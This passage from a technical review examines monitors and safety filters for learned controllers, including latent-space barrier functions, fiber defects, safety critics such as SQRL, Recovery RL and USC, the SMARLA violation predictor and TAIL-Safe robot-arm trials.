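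Lutkus and colleagues deal with fibers by restricting where the signal may be positive. They count a latent state as safe only if no unsafe state maps to it, and the certified region may contain only safe latent states. One unsafe state therefore disqualifies its whole fiber. For the two vehicles, this rule disqualifies no safe states, because the latent state contains their relative position and so every state on a fiber has the same distance between them. A learned encoder does not guarantee that the states on a fiber are all safe or all unsafe.

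### A perfect model and a signal that always reads safe

The system with which Mootz and colleagues prove their impossibility result has only two variables:

dx₁/dt = u + c·x₂

dx₂/dt = b·x₁ − a·x₂

Here u is the action. The encoder keeps x₁ and drops x₂, so z = x₁. The margin depends on both variables, for example

l = 1 − x₁ − 0.5·x₂

With c = 0, x₂ has no effect on x₁, and with a = −1, x₂ grows at a rate proportional to its size. Consider two runs that both start at x₁ = 0, with a controller that does nothing (u = 0). In the first, x₂ starts at 0 and stays there, and the margin stays at 1. In the second, x₂ starts at 0.1 and grows exponentially, so the margin is 1 − 0.05·exp(t), which turns negative at about t = 3 and reaches roughly −1,100 by t = 10. In both runs, z is 0 throughout.

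The correct world model for z is dz/dt = u. It makes no error, so the margin for model error is zero. The signal h = 1 − z is a valid barrier function and equals 1 throughout both runs. No other function of z would help, because a certificate would have to stay below a margin that falls forever, and any function of z is constant while z is constant.

This is consistent with the theorem of Lutkus and colleagues. Every fiber of this system contains an unsafe state, so no latent state counts as safe under their definition, and the theorem certifies none. However, someone who checked only the model error would have found no error.

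### The three conditions

The proof needs x₂ to be unobservable (it never influences z), unstable, and unboundedly relevant to safety (the margin falls without limit along the reachable part of a fiber).

If c is not zero, x₂ affects x₁ and therefore z, so a monitor can calculate x₂ as (dz/dt − u)/c. When c is small, however, this calculation magnifies measurement errors. At c = 0.01, an error of 0.001 in the measured dz/dt becomes an error of 0.1 in x₂.

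If a is positive, x₂ decays towards a value determined by x₁. As long as x₁ stays within limits, so does x₂, and every fiber has a finite worst margin.

Dropping the third property also restores a certificate, even though the features still do not show x₂ and x₂ keeps growing. Mootz and colleagues replace x₂ in the margin with tanh(x₂), which levels off at 1. The margin is then never below 0.5 − x₁, so h = 0.5 − z is a certificate. It is cautious because it rules out every state with x₁ above 0.5, although a state with x₂ = 0 is safe up to x₁ = 1.

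### Why memory does not help

Past readings can reveal a car's speed, but in the two runs above, z and u are the same at every moment. Any monitor that uses only past latent states and actions therefore computes the same result in both runs, so it must either raise a false alarm in the safe run or miss the failure in the other.

The argument applies to any function of the record, including recurrent networks and value estimates over long histories. It also applies to checking whether a world model is still reliable by comparing its predicted latent states with the actual ones, which in this case never differ.

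A different controller might expose the hidden variable, because the states are defined as indistinguishable only under the actions that the present controller takes. Braking lightly, for example, would give some information about the road's grip. Such test actions can work only in nonlinear systems, because in a linear system, if one sequence of actions fails to separate two states, every other sequence fails too.

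In *When are safety filters safe?*, Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025) analyse a related failure that the safety filter itself causes. A filter built on a barrier function enforces its constraint, but its corrections can make other state variables grow without limit, even where they would have stayed bounded without the filter. In their setting the growing variables are measured, so a second monitor could track them. In the two-variable system, x₂ grows without a filter acting on the system, and nothing downstream of the encoder receives it.

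### The transfer bound

When the worst margin on each fiber is finite, a latent signal can still guarantee something about the true state. Mootz and colleagues choose one reachable state on each fiber as a reference, written x_z, and define the fiber defect as the largest drop in margin from the reference to any other reachable state on that fiber:

D(z) = max over reachable x on the fiber of [ l(x_z) − l(x) ]

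A defect of zero means that no state on the fiber is less safe than the reference. The designer must also ensure that the signal does not exceed the margin at the reference, that is, h(z) ≤ l(x_z).

The bound then follows in two steps. Any state on the fiber has a margin of at least l(x_z) − D(z), and therefore of at least h(z) − D(z). If the system starts with h at or above −L·μ/α, the argument of Lutkus and colleagues keeps it there. Writing D̄ for the largest defect on any reachable fiber gives

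l(x) ≥ h(z) − D(z) ≥ −(L·μ/α + D̄)

The first margin covers errors in the world model, and the second covers information the encoder discards. Improving the world model reduces only the first margin.

The final lower limit is negative, so the bound does not yet guarantee safety. A filter has to intervene earlier by the sum of both margins, and its designer must check again that the barrier inequality holds at the new boundary. A monitor that checks only the present state can use the first inequality alone. If it raises an alarm whenever h(z) is below D(z), the constraint holds whenever there is no alarm.

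In the two-variable system, let b = 1, a = 0.8, u = 0 and x₁ = 0.5, and let x₂ start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. The signal h = 1 − z equals 0.5. With the reference at x₂ = 0, the least safe reachable state has x₂ = 0.8, so the defect is 0.4. The true margin is therefore at least 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, and it equals 0.1 in the worst case.

Mootz and colleagues then varied the damping, a. The hidden variable x₂ tends towards 0.5/a, so it can grow larger when damping is weaker. At a = 0.5, the worst margin reaches zero. At a = 0.1, x₂ tends towards 5 and the margin tends towards −2. The signal is 0.5 in every case.

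Computing the defect requires searching every fiber for its least safe state. The dynamics give a looser upper bound if the hidden variables contract, meaning that two copies of the system with the same z but different hidden values move closer together at some rate a. If the hidden part starts within V₀ of zero and the rest of the system pushes on it with a strength of at most κ, it stays within V₀ + κ/a of zero. Each fiber is then at most twice that wide, and the defect is at most this width times the steepest slope of the margin along the fiber. For the example with a = 0.8, the bound is 1.425, more than three times the actual defect of 0.4. The bound also exceeds the signal of 0.5, so a designer using it would conclude that the signal guarantees nothing.

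### A test for linear systems

For a linear system, dx/dt = Ax + Bu with z = Cx, Mootz and colleagues give a test that needs neither a controller nor a barrier function. It first finds the directions that never affect z, which are the vectors v with C·Aᵏ·v = 0 for every k. It then separates the hidden directions along which a disturbance dies out from those along which it grows. If the margin does not change along any of the growing directions, the constraint is safety-detectable.

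In the two-variable system with c = 0, the only hidden direction is x₂. The test fails when a is negative and the margin is 1 − x₁ − 0.5·x₂, because x₂ grows and the margin depends on it. If the margin is 1 − x₁ instead, the test passes even though x₂ still grows without limit, because safety no longer depends on x₂. The test also passes when c is nonzero, because nothing is hidden.

If the constraint is safety-detectable, every barrier that meets the conditions of the transfer bound carries over to the real system with a finite margin. If the constraint is not safety-detectable, no continuous function of z is a certificate. Both results assume that the visible part of the state stays bounded and that the set of starting states is bounded. The negative result also assumes that the possible starting states include a small region around a state whose margin does not grow without limit. The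 same results hold, under the same assumptions, when the controller has a memory.

The idea has an older form in control theory, called functional detectability. For a linear system, *Nonlinear Functional Estimation* (2023) defines it as the requirement that each mode, or independent pattern of motion, either dies out, shows up in the measurements or has no effect on the quantity of interest. This is a much weaker requirement than ordinary detectability, which *Unified Eigenvalue-Eigenspace Criteria for Functional Properties of Linear Systems* (2026) notes is the case where the quantity of interest is the whole state. For example, a monitor for an overheating motor can ignore any variable that has no effect on temperature.

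The test does not cover hidden variables that neither grow nor decay on their own. Such a variable can still drift without limit under a steady push, so the designer has to examine the reachable fibers directly.

### Two carts with the same readings

Mootz and colleagues simulated a cartpole, a standard test system in control engineering in which the controller has to keep a pole upright by moving the cart it is hinged to. The cart runs on a track that extends 2 m either side of the centre. The margin is 1 − |p|/2, where p is the cart's position in metres from the centre, so it is 1 at the centre and 0 at either end.

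Their first encoder keeps only the pole's angle and rate of rotation. That is enough for balancing because, on a frictionless track, the pole's motion depends on the force applied to the cart but not on the cart's position or speed. The world model can therefore leave out the cart without losing accuracy. But once the pole is upright and the controller has nothing to correct, a cart that is already moving keeps rolling.

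Two runs started with the pole tilted by 0.1 radians. In the first, the cart stood still at the centre, and in the second it was 1.5 m from the centre and moving at 0.5 m/s. The latent states, actions and prediction errors were identical throughout. The first cart left the track after 9.0 seconds, and the second left it at the opposite end after 1.8 seconds. Both runs failed, so an alarm at the start would have been correct in both, but no monitor that relies only on this encoder's output could predict how much time was left. An alarm at 5 seconds would have come 4 seconds before the first cart left the track and more than 3 seconds after the second did.

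### Learned encoders

The pole-only encoder was a deliberate choice. To see what training produces, Mootz and colleagues trained small networks that compress the cartpole's four state variables to two numbers. The training loss is an average over the data of

(error in predicting the motion of z)² + (error in imitating the expert's action)² + w·(error in recovering p from z)²

The last term, the safety readout, trains the encoder so that a linear function of the latent state reproduces the cart's position. The experiment compared 30 encoders trained with the term's weight w set to 10 and 30 trained with w = 0, using matching random seeds and the same 40 runs of an expert controller. The comparison excludes one encoder trained without the readout term because it produced a controller that left the track.

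| | Without readout term | With readout term |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in recovering the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Average model error | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Median estimated fiber defect | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable bound | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

A defect of 0.803 corresponds to about 1.6 m of track, and one of 0.032 to about 6 cm. Some encoders trained without the readout gave almost the same latent state to a cart near the centre and a cart about 1.5 m away. The estimated defects of encoders trained with and without the readout did not overlap, but both groups imitated the expert equally well.

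Model error did not distinguish the two groups of encoders. It ranged from 0.23 to 2.27 without the readout and from 0.38 to 3.49 with it. The average error was slightly higher for the encoders that had kept the cart's position, so choosing an encoder by the accuracy of its world model would, if anything, have favoured those that had not.

Mootz and colleagues call a bound non-vacuous, meaning usable, if the signal's highest possible value exceeds the sum of the two margins, so that at least some states would count as safe. The number of usable bounds depends on α, a constant the designer chooses. With the readout, 3, 19, 29 and 30 of the 30 bounds were usable for α equal to 1, 2, 4 and 8 respectively. Without the readout, none were usable at any of these values.

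All 59 controllers in the comparison kept the cart on the track, so the split does not mean that one group was more dangerous. The encoders without the readout gave no basis for predicting that the cart would stay on the track. Only the excluded encoder had an observed failure. In one of its five test runs, the cart reached the end of the track while the signal was still 0.26.

These estimates do not certify anything, because they come from states that the simulated runs happened to visit, and both methods used to estimate the defect can make it too large or too small. The encoders also had an easy task, since they received the true physical state as input and learned from true states, exact rates of change and an expert with full information. An encoder that works from camera images has none of these. Using the readout term also requires knowing in advance which variable matters for safety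 and being able to record it during training.

### What training keeps

An encoder can lose a dangerous variable even when nothing goes wrong in training. Many world models learn by predicting the next latent state, with a penalty that stops the encoder from giving every observation the same z. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) proves that this loss can reach its minimum while the encoder discards every unstable direction. The proof uses a linear system whose stable variables evolve independently of the unstable ones. An encoder that keeps only the stable variables predicts them perfectly, and rescaling them minimizes the penalty.

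They also trained world models on images of a cartpole. They derived a simple feedback controller from the standard models, and it balanced the pole in none of ten trials. Planners that searched through action sequences with the same models succeeded in at least nine out of ten, so the encoders had not lost the information altogether.

Their remedy is to make the model reconstruct the actions taken between two latent states, which raised the feedback controller's success rate to 100%. For linear systems, they prove that perfect reconstruction preserves every direction that the actions can influence within the chosen number of steps. The proof does not cover hazards unaffected by the actions, such as the position of a fixed obstacle.

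*Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025) restricts from the outset which functions the encoder can represent and lets each latent state have several possible successors, so that a proof in the latent space also holds for the real system. This approach does not help with monitoring an encoder that is already trained.

Measuring the fiber defect of such an encoder requires the true state and a numerical margin, and most operating data contain neither. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, note that "safe" and "unsafe" labels are a poor substitute for the margin, because the defect is then 1 if even one fiber contains both, however good the encoder is otherwise. They propose counting how many safe cases share a region of the latent space with an unsafe one. They also distinguish variables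 that the encoder dropped, which a second encoder trained on safety labels can recover, from variables that the sensors never registered, which require another sensor.

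## Simulation experiments with learned risk estimates

Approximate linear programming and the fiber defect both require knowing the system's dynamics or searching its states. Most designers of learned monitors can do neither, so they run a controller in a simulator, record which runs violate the constraint, and fit a neural network to the records. The result is usually a safety critic, which predicts future violation from a state and a proposed action.

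### How a safety critic learns

*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) describes SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), and later methods reuse its training procedure. The simulator labels a state 1 if it breaks the constraint, for instance if a walking robot has fallen, and 0 otherwise. It ends the run at the first violation. Recognising a fall is easy, and nobody has to specify which postures lead to one.

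For every recorded step, in which action a takes the system from state s to state s′, the procedure computes a target:

target = 1 if s is a violation, and otherwise γ·Q(s′, a′)

Q is the critic's current estimate, and a′ is an action the controller would choose in s′. The procedure then adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between Q(s, a) and the target. If γ is 0.7 and a run ends in a fall, the fallen state has a target of 1, the step before it 0.7, and the step before that 0.49. Each target depends on the estimate for the next state, so information about the fall spreads slowly to earlier steps, and the procedure has to replay stored steps many times. A delayed copy of the network supplies the estimates used in the targets so that the targets don't shift with every adjustment.

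Training a critic for the safety value follows the same routine, with margins in place of labels. The targets come from the discounted safety-value formula, with Q(s′, a′) as the value of the next state. For example, if the current margin is 4 m, the estimate for the next state is −2 m, and γ is 0.9, the target is −1.4 m.

When the robot is running, SQRL draws several candidate actions from the controller, rejects those with an estimated risk above a threshold (0.1 by default) and picks one of the rest. If every candidate is above the threshold, SQRL picks the one with the lowest estimated risk. A monitor that only warns could apply the same threshold to the action the controller proposes.

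### How far ahead the critic can warn

Srinivasan and colleagues used a default discount factor of 0.7, so a fall that is certain to happen in k steps has a value of 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.12 at six steps and 0.08 at seven. With a threshold of 0.1, even a perfect critic gives at most six steps' warning of a fall, in runs of up to 500 steps on their simulated walking robot.

A low but steady risk can fail to trigger the alarm. If the robot has a 1% chance of falling at every step, the discounted value is only 0.023, even though the robot has a 99.3% chance of falling within 500 steps. More training wouldn't raise the critic's estimate, because 0.023 is the correct discounted value.

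A higher discount factor (γ) gives earlier warnings, but only up to a point. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) mapped its critic's risk estimates in simulated navigation tasks. As γ increased, the estimated risk rose more gradually towards the obstacles. At the highest setting, it spread so widely that safe and unsafe states were hard to tell apart. With γ at 0.99 and a threshold of 0.1, the estimate would exceed the threshold even if an inevitable violation were 229 steps away, and a half-trained controller may well hit something within that many steps from almost anywhere.

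Raising the threshold to accept more risk also shortens the warning before a failure that is certain to happen. In one SQRL task, a simulated walker could reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or take a longer way round. With a threshold of 0.05 it went round, and with 0.2 it crossed the bridge. At the discount factor listed for this task, 0.65, the risk estimate for a certain fall exceeds 0.05 six steps ahead but exceeds 0.2 only three steps ahead.

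### Estimates that go out of date

Because the target contains the controller's next action a′, the estimate applies only to that controller. Early in training, a controller moves more or less at random, and even a careful step is often followed by a fall. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a critic trained on all the stored runs may still rate the careful step as dangerous after the controller has learned to follow it up safely. Underestimating the risk is worse for a monitor, and a critic trained on an earlier, slower version of a controller may do this once the controller learns to move faster.

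SQRL therefore keeps a small separate store of runs by the latest controller and trains the critic on those. On the walking robot, this reduced falls during pre-training and led to higher task reward afterwards, because the critic was less pessimistic.

In the theory, a′ comes from the controller with its filter on, but the code takes it from the unfiltered controller because the critic rejects nearly every action at the start of training. The targets therefore describe what would happen without the filter. This is the right prediction for a monitor that only warns, but it doesn't match how the controller behaves when the critic is used as a filter.

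### SQRL, Recovery RL and conservative critics

SQRL trains in two phases. The critic and controller first learn an easier task in which failures are tolerable, and the controller then learns a harder one while the critic screens its actions. The walking robot practised at 0.3 m/s before learning to move at 0.4 m/s, and a simulated five-fingered hand practised quarter turns of a cube before attempting larger ones. In the harder phase, the bridge walker fell in about 1% of runs and the walking robot in about 5%. The walking robot fell about three times as often with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm without a safety critic. On the cube task, SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but soft actor-critic performed the task better.

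Srinivasan and colleagues also prove that the filtered controller's discounted failure probability stays below the threshold. The proof assumes an exact critic and pre-training data that cover every state and action encountered later. It also assumes that in every state short of failure there is an action with some chance of avoiding failure on the next step, which rules out irrecoverable states. Srinivasan and colleagues state that they make these assumptions for the analysis, not for the experiments.

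Recovery RL uses a similar critic but adds a second controller, which learns to minimise the critic's risk estimate. This second controller takes over whenever the task controller proposes an action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, so the task controller can optimise for its task. To stop the task controller from repeatedly proposing the same blocked action, Recovery RL records the proposed action in the training data as if the system had carried it out. Without this step, the system rarely completed its task.

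Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, including steering through a maze from images and pulling out a block without toppling its neighbours. They scored each method by dividing its successes by its violations, after adding one to each count. Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. Four of the competing methods, including SQRL, used the same pre-trained critic, so the comparison mostly measures how a system responds when the critic estimates high risk. The score is also a poor measure of how often violations occur, because 99 successes with 9 violations and 9 successes with none both give a score of 10.

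In most of the tasks, the recovery controller was already in control when a violation occurred. The critic had correctly predicted the violation, but the recovery controller failed to prevent it. Thananjeyan and colleagues find this encouraging, because a system without a good recovery controller could use the critic's predictions to alert a human supervisor. The supervisor would need enough time to act.

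A third design is meant to make the critic err on the side of caution. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train the critic to give pessimistic estimates and derive an upper bound on the probability of catastrophic failure at every stage of training. They also prove that in the long run their method converges no more slowly than ordinary reinforcement learning.

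*Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) notes that this training makes the estimate conservative on average but not at every state. Suppose three states have true risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and the critic estimates 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The average estimate is higher than the average risk, as intended, but with a threshold of 0.5 the monitor raises two false alarms and misses the dangerous state. The paper also compared critics with the true safety value on a double integrator, a system with only a position and a velocity, much like the braking car. SQRL's critic identified most safe states correctly, but the result depended heavily on the threshold.

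### A penalty that discounting cannot shrink

Sue and colleagues change the reward so that violations far in the future still count. They give a reward between 0 and 1 for every safe step, with more for being further from danger. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* uses a fixed penalty of 1/(1 − γ), so a run that is certain to fail can still have a positive value, and look safe, if the failure is far enough in the future.

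They replace the fixed penalty with 1/(γᵗ(1 − γ)), where t is the time at which the violation occurs. Discounting back to the start of the run cancels the factor γᵗ, so the discounted penalty is always 1/(1 − γ). The k safe steps before the violation can earn at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ), so the total is at most −γᵏ/(1 − γ), which is negative however far away the violation is.

The sign is therefore right in theory, but a network may not learn it accurately. For a violation 500 steps away, the true value can be as close to zero as −0.66, on a scale where a safe state can score almost 100, so an error of less than 1% of that scale would hide the violation. The penalty also grows to about 15,000 over those 500 steps, which is why Sue and colleagues limit the length of training runs.

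Their critic estimates the rescue value, because its target uses the best available action instead of the controller's own. A designer can therefore attach the filter to another controller without retraining the critic, but the filter's alarms come as late as those based on any rescue value.

### More caution where the critic is uncertain

Pessimism reduces performance, because a critic that exaggerates every risk gives the controller little information about which actions are safer. In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) try to limit the pessimism to places where it is needed. Their Uncertain Safety Critic (USC) scores each stored step by how strongly a small change to it would alter the critic's parameters. A high score indicates that little other data supports the estimate. The weight of the conservative term in training grows with the logarithm of this score,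 and doubles when the predicted cost is above average.

USC also creates artificial targets for the most uncertain steps by interpolating between nearby steps where the critic is confident. Without these targets, costs were higher on all six test tasks. But interpolated targets can be wrong near a sharp boundary. If the critic is confident that cars at 6.0 and 6.2 m/s will stop in time, the nearest-neighbour target for a car at 6.4 m/s would also be safe, even though that car hits the wall.

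The table gives the average reward and cost per run. Higher rewards and lower costs are better.

| Task | No critic | Standard critic | Conservative critic | USC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
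| FetchReach | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Bethell and colleagues summarise the result as roughly 40% fewer safety violations, citing CarButton1, where USC's cost is 37% below that of the algorithm with no critic. Both older critics have a lower cost than USC on that task. On CarButton2 the standard critic's cost is a third lower than USC's, but its reward is also less than a third of USC's. USC seems to be the better compromise between reward and cost on most of these tasks, though it does not always have the lower cost.

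A separate test on CarGoal2 is more informative for monitoring. Bethell and colleagues compared each critic's map of predicted cost with the true hazards. USC's error in the slope of the map was 0.10, against 0.58 for the standard critic and 1.95 for the conservative one. The conservative critic had the smallest error in the contrast between safe and unsafe areas, 0.04 against USC's 0.08. An alarm with a fixed threshold depends more on this contrast than on the slope, so the best critic for training a controller may not be the best monitor.

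### Predicting violations from task values

All these critics learn from violation labels while the controller is training. *SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) instead adds a monitor to an already trained controller. The monitor takes only the controller's Q-values as input, which estimate how much task reward each available action will bring.

SMARLA first groups similar states. It divides each Q-value by a chosen width d, rounds up, and puts two states in the same group if the results match for every action. With d = 0.2 and two actions, Q-values of 3.05 and 3.31 become 16 and 17. A state with values of 3.19 and 3.25 falls into the same group, but one with 3.21 and 3.31 doesn't, because 3.21 becomes 17. In a highway-driving task, this grouping reduced 115,730 recorded states to 136 groups.

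The monitor represents a run as a list of ones and zeros showing which groups the controller has visited so far. A random forest, a collection of decision trees each trained on a different random sample of the runs, converts this list into a probability of violation. The researchers trained the forest on 2,200 to 4,000 runs per task, of which 5.6% to 12.7% ended in a violation.

SMARLA raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95% confidence interval around the trees' average prediction reaches 50%. The interval narrows when the trees agree more, but also when the designer adds more trees. It therefore measures how precisely the forest's average is known, and the predicted probability can still be wrong.

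Zolfagharian and colleagues let 1,000 runs of each task finish without intervening. A violation meant leaving the track in Cart-Pole, crossing the left border in Mountain-Car (where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill), and colliding with another vehicle in the highway task.

| Task | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average lead time | Shortest lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
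| Cart-Pole | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 steps | 67 steps |
| Mountain-Car | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 steps | 57 steps |
| Highway driving | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 steps | 1 step |

On the highway task, the monitor missed about a third of the collisions. The paper still reports a recall of 96.6% for this task because it averages the recall for safe and unsafe runs, weighted by the number of each. A monitor that never raised an alarm would score 94.1% on that measure. The abstract says predictions come about halfway through a run. This is also true of the highway task, but half a run there can be just three steps.

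Waiting for the lower end of the interval to reach 50% removed all the false alarms in Cart-Pole. It also reduced the average lead time to 83 steps and the shortest to 8.

### When the reward ignores the constraint

SMARLA can only work if task values carry information about danger, as they do in all three tests. The highway controller loses reward for a collision, the Mountain-Car controller receives −200 for crossing the border, and the Cart-Pole controller earns no further reward after leaving the track because the run ends.

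Suppose instead that a warehouse robot earns reward for delivering parcels and has to keep its motor below 90 °C. Neither the reward nor the robot's movement depends on the temperature, and overheating doesn't end the run. The state is (x, y), where x covers everything that affects deliveries and y is the temperature. We can compute the optimal Q-values by starting from zero everywhere and updating repeatedly. Each update uses only the reward and the value of the next x, so the Q-values don't depend on y. Robots at 40 °C and 89 °C with the same x therefore have identical Q-values for every action and fall into the same group, however small d is. The group then contains both safe and unsafe states, like a set of states that an encoder maps to the same output because it has dropped a variable.

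The list of visited groups may still help. If the motor overheats only after long climbs, the list shows whether the robot has been on the ramps, and a variant of SMARLA that counts visits also shows how often. Neither version can identify a robot with a blocked fan. If a temperature reading is among the inputs, a trained network's Q-values may vary slightly with it, but nothing in the training makes that variation correspond to the danger.

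Cart-Pole is a weak test of the same problem. Only leaving the track counts as a violation, but the run also ends if the pole falls. The controller loses the same future reward in both cases, so a low Q-value alone can't distinguish them. SMARLA still caught every violation, with 11 false alarms, perhaps because the Q-values of the separate actions differ between the two cases, or because the trained controller seldom let the pole fall. Zolfagharian and colleagues did not test a reward that is independent of the constraint.

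### Errors outside the training data

A network returns a number for any input, but the number may be wrong for states and actions unlike anything in its data. In a safety critic these errors can spread, because the target for a recorded step includes the estimate Q(s′, a′), and a′ may be an action that no recorded run took in s′. If the network outputs 0.05 for an action with a true risk of 0.9, the steps leading up to it will also appear safe.

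Choosing actions by their estimated risk makes this worse. If ten actions all have a true risk of 0.5, and the critic's errors are independent and spread evenly between −0.2 and +0.2, the action with the lowest estimate will have an estimated risk of 0.34 on average. A recovery controller that minimises the estimate would choose that action, although it is no safer than the others. Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher estimate, which in this example raises the average to 0.41. The improvement would be smaller in practice, since two networks trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes. The researchers suspect that critic errors also explain why, on the block tasks, a recovery controller that planned ahead with a learned model of the system did much better than one that simply followed the critic.

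The most direct remedy is to collect examples of failure. Before training, Thananjeyan and colleagues deliberately steered the simulated system into obstacles and knocked blocks over. Leaving out this preparation hurt performance far more than freezing the critic and recovery controller afterwards. For one of the block tasks, 1,000 recorded steps were enough, but performance dropped sharply with fewer. SQRL's pre-training also favours actions just below the risk threshold, where it is most important for the critic to learn to distinguish safe from unsafe.

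Another form of the problem arises in SMARLA when a run enters a group of states that was absent from the training data. The monitor can either stop the run or ignore the group. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose to ignore such groups because they were rare in their tests. As a result, a controller that enters only unfamiliar groups adds nothing to the list, and the estimated risk does not change. Raising an alarm for unfamiliar groups would be safer but would probably produce more false alarms.

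### Limits of the simulated tests

Most of these experiments measure the controller and its filter together, by counting falls, costs or completed tasks. A filter can reduce violations in a test even when its alarms are mostly false, because blocking many harmless actions only lowers the reward somewhat. SMARLA is the only system described here with published lead times and counts of missed failures and false alarms from runs without intervention.

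SMARLA's long lead times may be partly due to its simulators. In Cart-Pole and Mountain-Car, the controller and the physics are both deterministic, so the starting position determines whether the run will fail. An early alarm there means that the monitor has detected a bad starting position. In the highway simulator, where other vehicles matter and the controller sees only those nearby, the lead time fell to about three steps.

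Catching 99 out of 99 violations is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. Violations are also far more common in these tests than they should be in service. At Cart-Pole's false-alarm rate of 1.2%, a system that fails once in 10,000 runs would produce about 120 false alarms for every real failure.

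## Robot trials of value-based monitors

A safety critic learns from failures, but each failure on a real robot may break an object or damage the arm. Researchers therefore produce most failures in a simulator built from photographs or in a learned world model, then test the finished system on the robot. In the main trials, a controller uses camera images to move a robot arm at a table.

### The three scores in TAIL-Safe

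*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) monitors a robot arm controller trained by imitation on 45 demonstrations per task, in which a person moved the arm by hand. In one task the arm picks a particular candy out of a cluttered workspace, and in the other it moves an object to a bowl. Such a controller can fail when an object is a few centimetres from its position in the demonstrations. The monitor predicts whether the task will succeed, so a missed grasp counts as a failure even if it causes no harm.

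The system computes three scores between 0 and 1. Visibility is highest when the object is in the middle of the camera image and falls towards the edges. Recognizability measures how closely the controller's internal description of the image matches those from the demonstrations. Graspability measures how well the gripper would line up with a good grasp after the proposed action. A small network called WeightNet combines the scores into an immediate margin:

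h = w₁·visibility + w₂·recognizability + w₃·graspability − τ

The weights add up to 1 and change with the state, because the gripper hides an object as it closes on it. Suppose the three scores are 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9 during a good grasp, and τ is 0.7. With equal weights, the weighted sum minus τ is −0.07, which causes a false alarm, while with weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 it is +0.10.

WeightNet learned from recorded runs labelled by outcome. It classified 268 of 270 runs correctly, whereas equal weights classified every run as a failure, including the 152 that succeeded. This comparison overstates the benefit of learning the weights, because equal weights still ranked most runs in the right order, with an AUROC of 0.935. A better threshold would have removed many of their false alarms.

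### Learning from simulated failures

The immediate margin can be positive in a run that is about to go wrong, so Ahmed and Begum also train a safety critic, Q. Its targets come from complete runs, worked backwards from the end:

y = min{ h, γ·y(next step) }, with a final value of +1 for success and −1 for failure

With γ at 0.99, discounting can bring a negative target closer to zero but cannot make it positive. A failure 100 steps away still gives a target of −0.37 or lower. Steps before a random disturbance that causes a failure also get negative targets, even though nothing at that point indicated a failure was coming. Like SQRL's, the targets apply only to the current controller.

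The failures came from a digital twin, a simulated copy of the workspace. Ahmed and Begum built it by Gaussian splatting, which fits a cloud of small coloured blobs to photographs so that software can draw the scene from new angles. This takes about 20 minutes with 100 photographs. In the twin, they moved objects by up to 5 cm, rotated them by up to 30 degrees and disturbed the controller's actions. About 40% of the roughly 500 runs per task failed. The twin reproduces the scene's appearance and the arm's movements, but not friction or contact forces. It predicted success for 8% of the grasp failures on the real robot, which suggests that the critic's estimates are slightly too high near contact.

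When Q falls below zero, the filter changes the proposed action in small steps, each in the direction that raises Q fastest. It stops when Q reaches zero or after ten steps, and takes 2.3 steps on average. This only works if Q slopes upwards towards good actions, so training shapes Q to peak at actions from successful runs and limits how steep it can be. In a test from 200 unsafe states, recovery worked 20% of the time with neither measure, 35% with the steepness limit alone and 100% with both.

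Ahmed and Begum prove that each recovery step raises Q by a minimum amount if the slope is large enough. But Q is a learned estimate, so if it is wrong about an action, the step can lead the arm towards that action. The proof also treats the limit on Q's slope as a limit on how quickly the slope changes, which is a different property.

### Results on the real arm

With displaced objects and unusual starting positions, the unfiltered controller succeeded in 25% of the candy runs and 20% of the pick-and-place runs. With TAIL-Safe, every run succeeded. The paper reports 50 runs per task for each condition, but 25% of 50 is 12.5, so one of those figures must be inexact. The filter made 0.80 recoveries per candy run and 0.85 per pick-and-place run, or about one for every run that would otherwise have failed.

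The improvement is far too large to be chance, but 50 successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The real objects also moved within the same 5 cm and 30 degrees as in the twin. Ahmed and Begum found the critic's predictions unreliable beyond those limits, and they found no usable safe set when the arm was far from any familiar posture.

In a separate test on recorded candy runs, the monitor classified 0.84% of unsafe steps as safe and 1.58% of safe steps as unsafe. Another count in the paper shows no unsafe steps classified as safe out of 18,844. The controller acts 20 times a second, and a filtered candy run on the real arm takes about 78 steps. With a 1.58% error rate, a run with no real danger would therefore contain 1.2 false alarms on average, though they may cluster in a few runs. These are much less of a problem for a filter that nudges the arm than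 for an operator who has to respond to each alarm.

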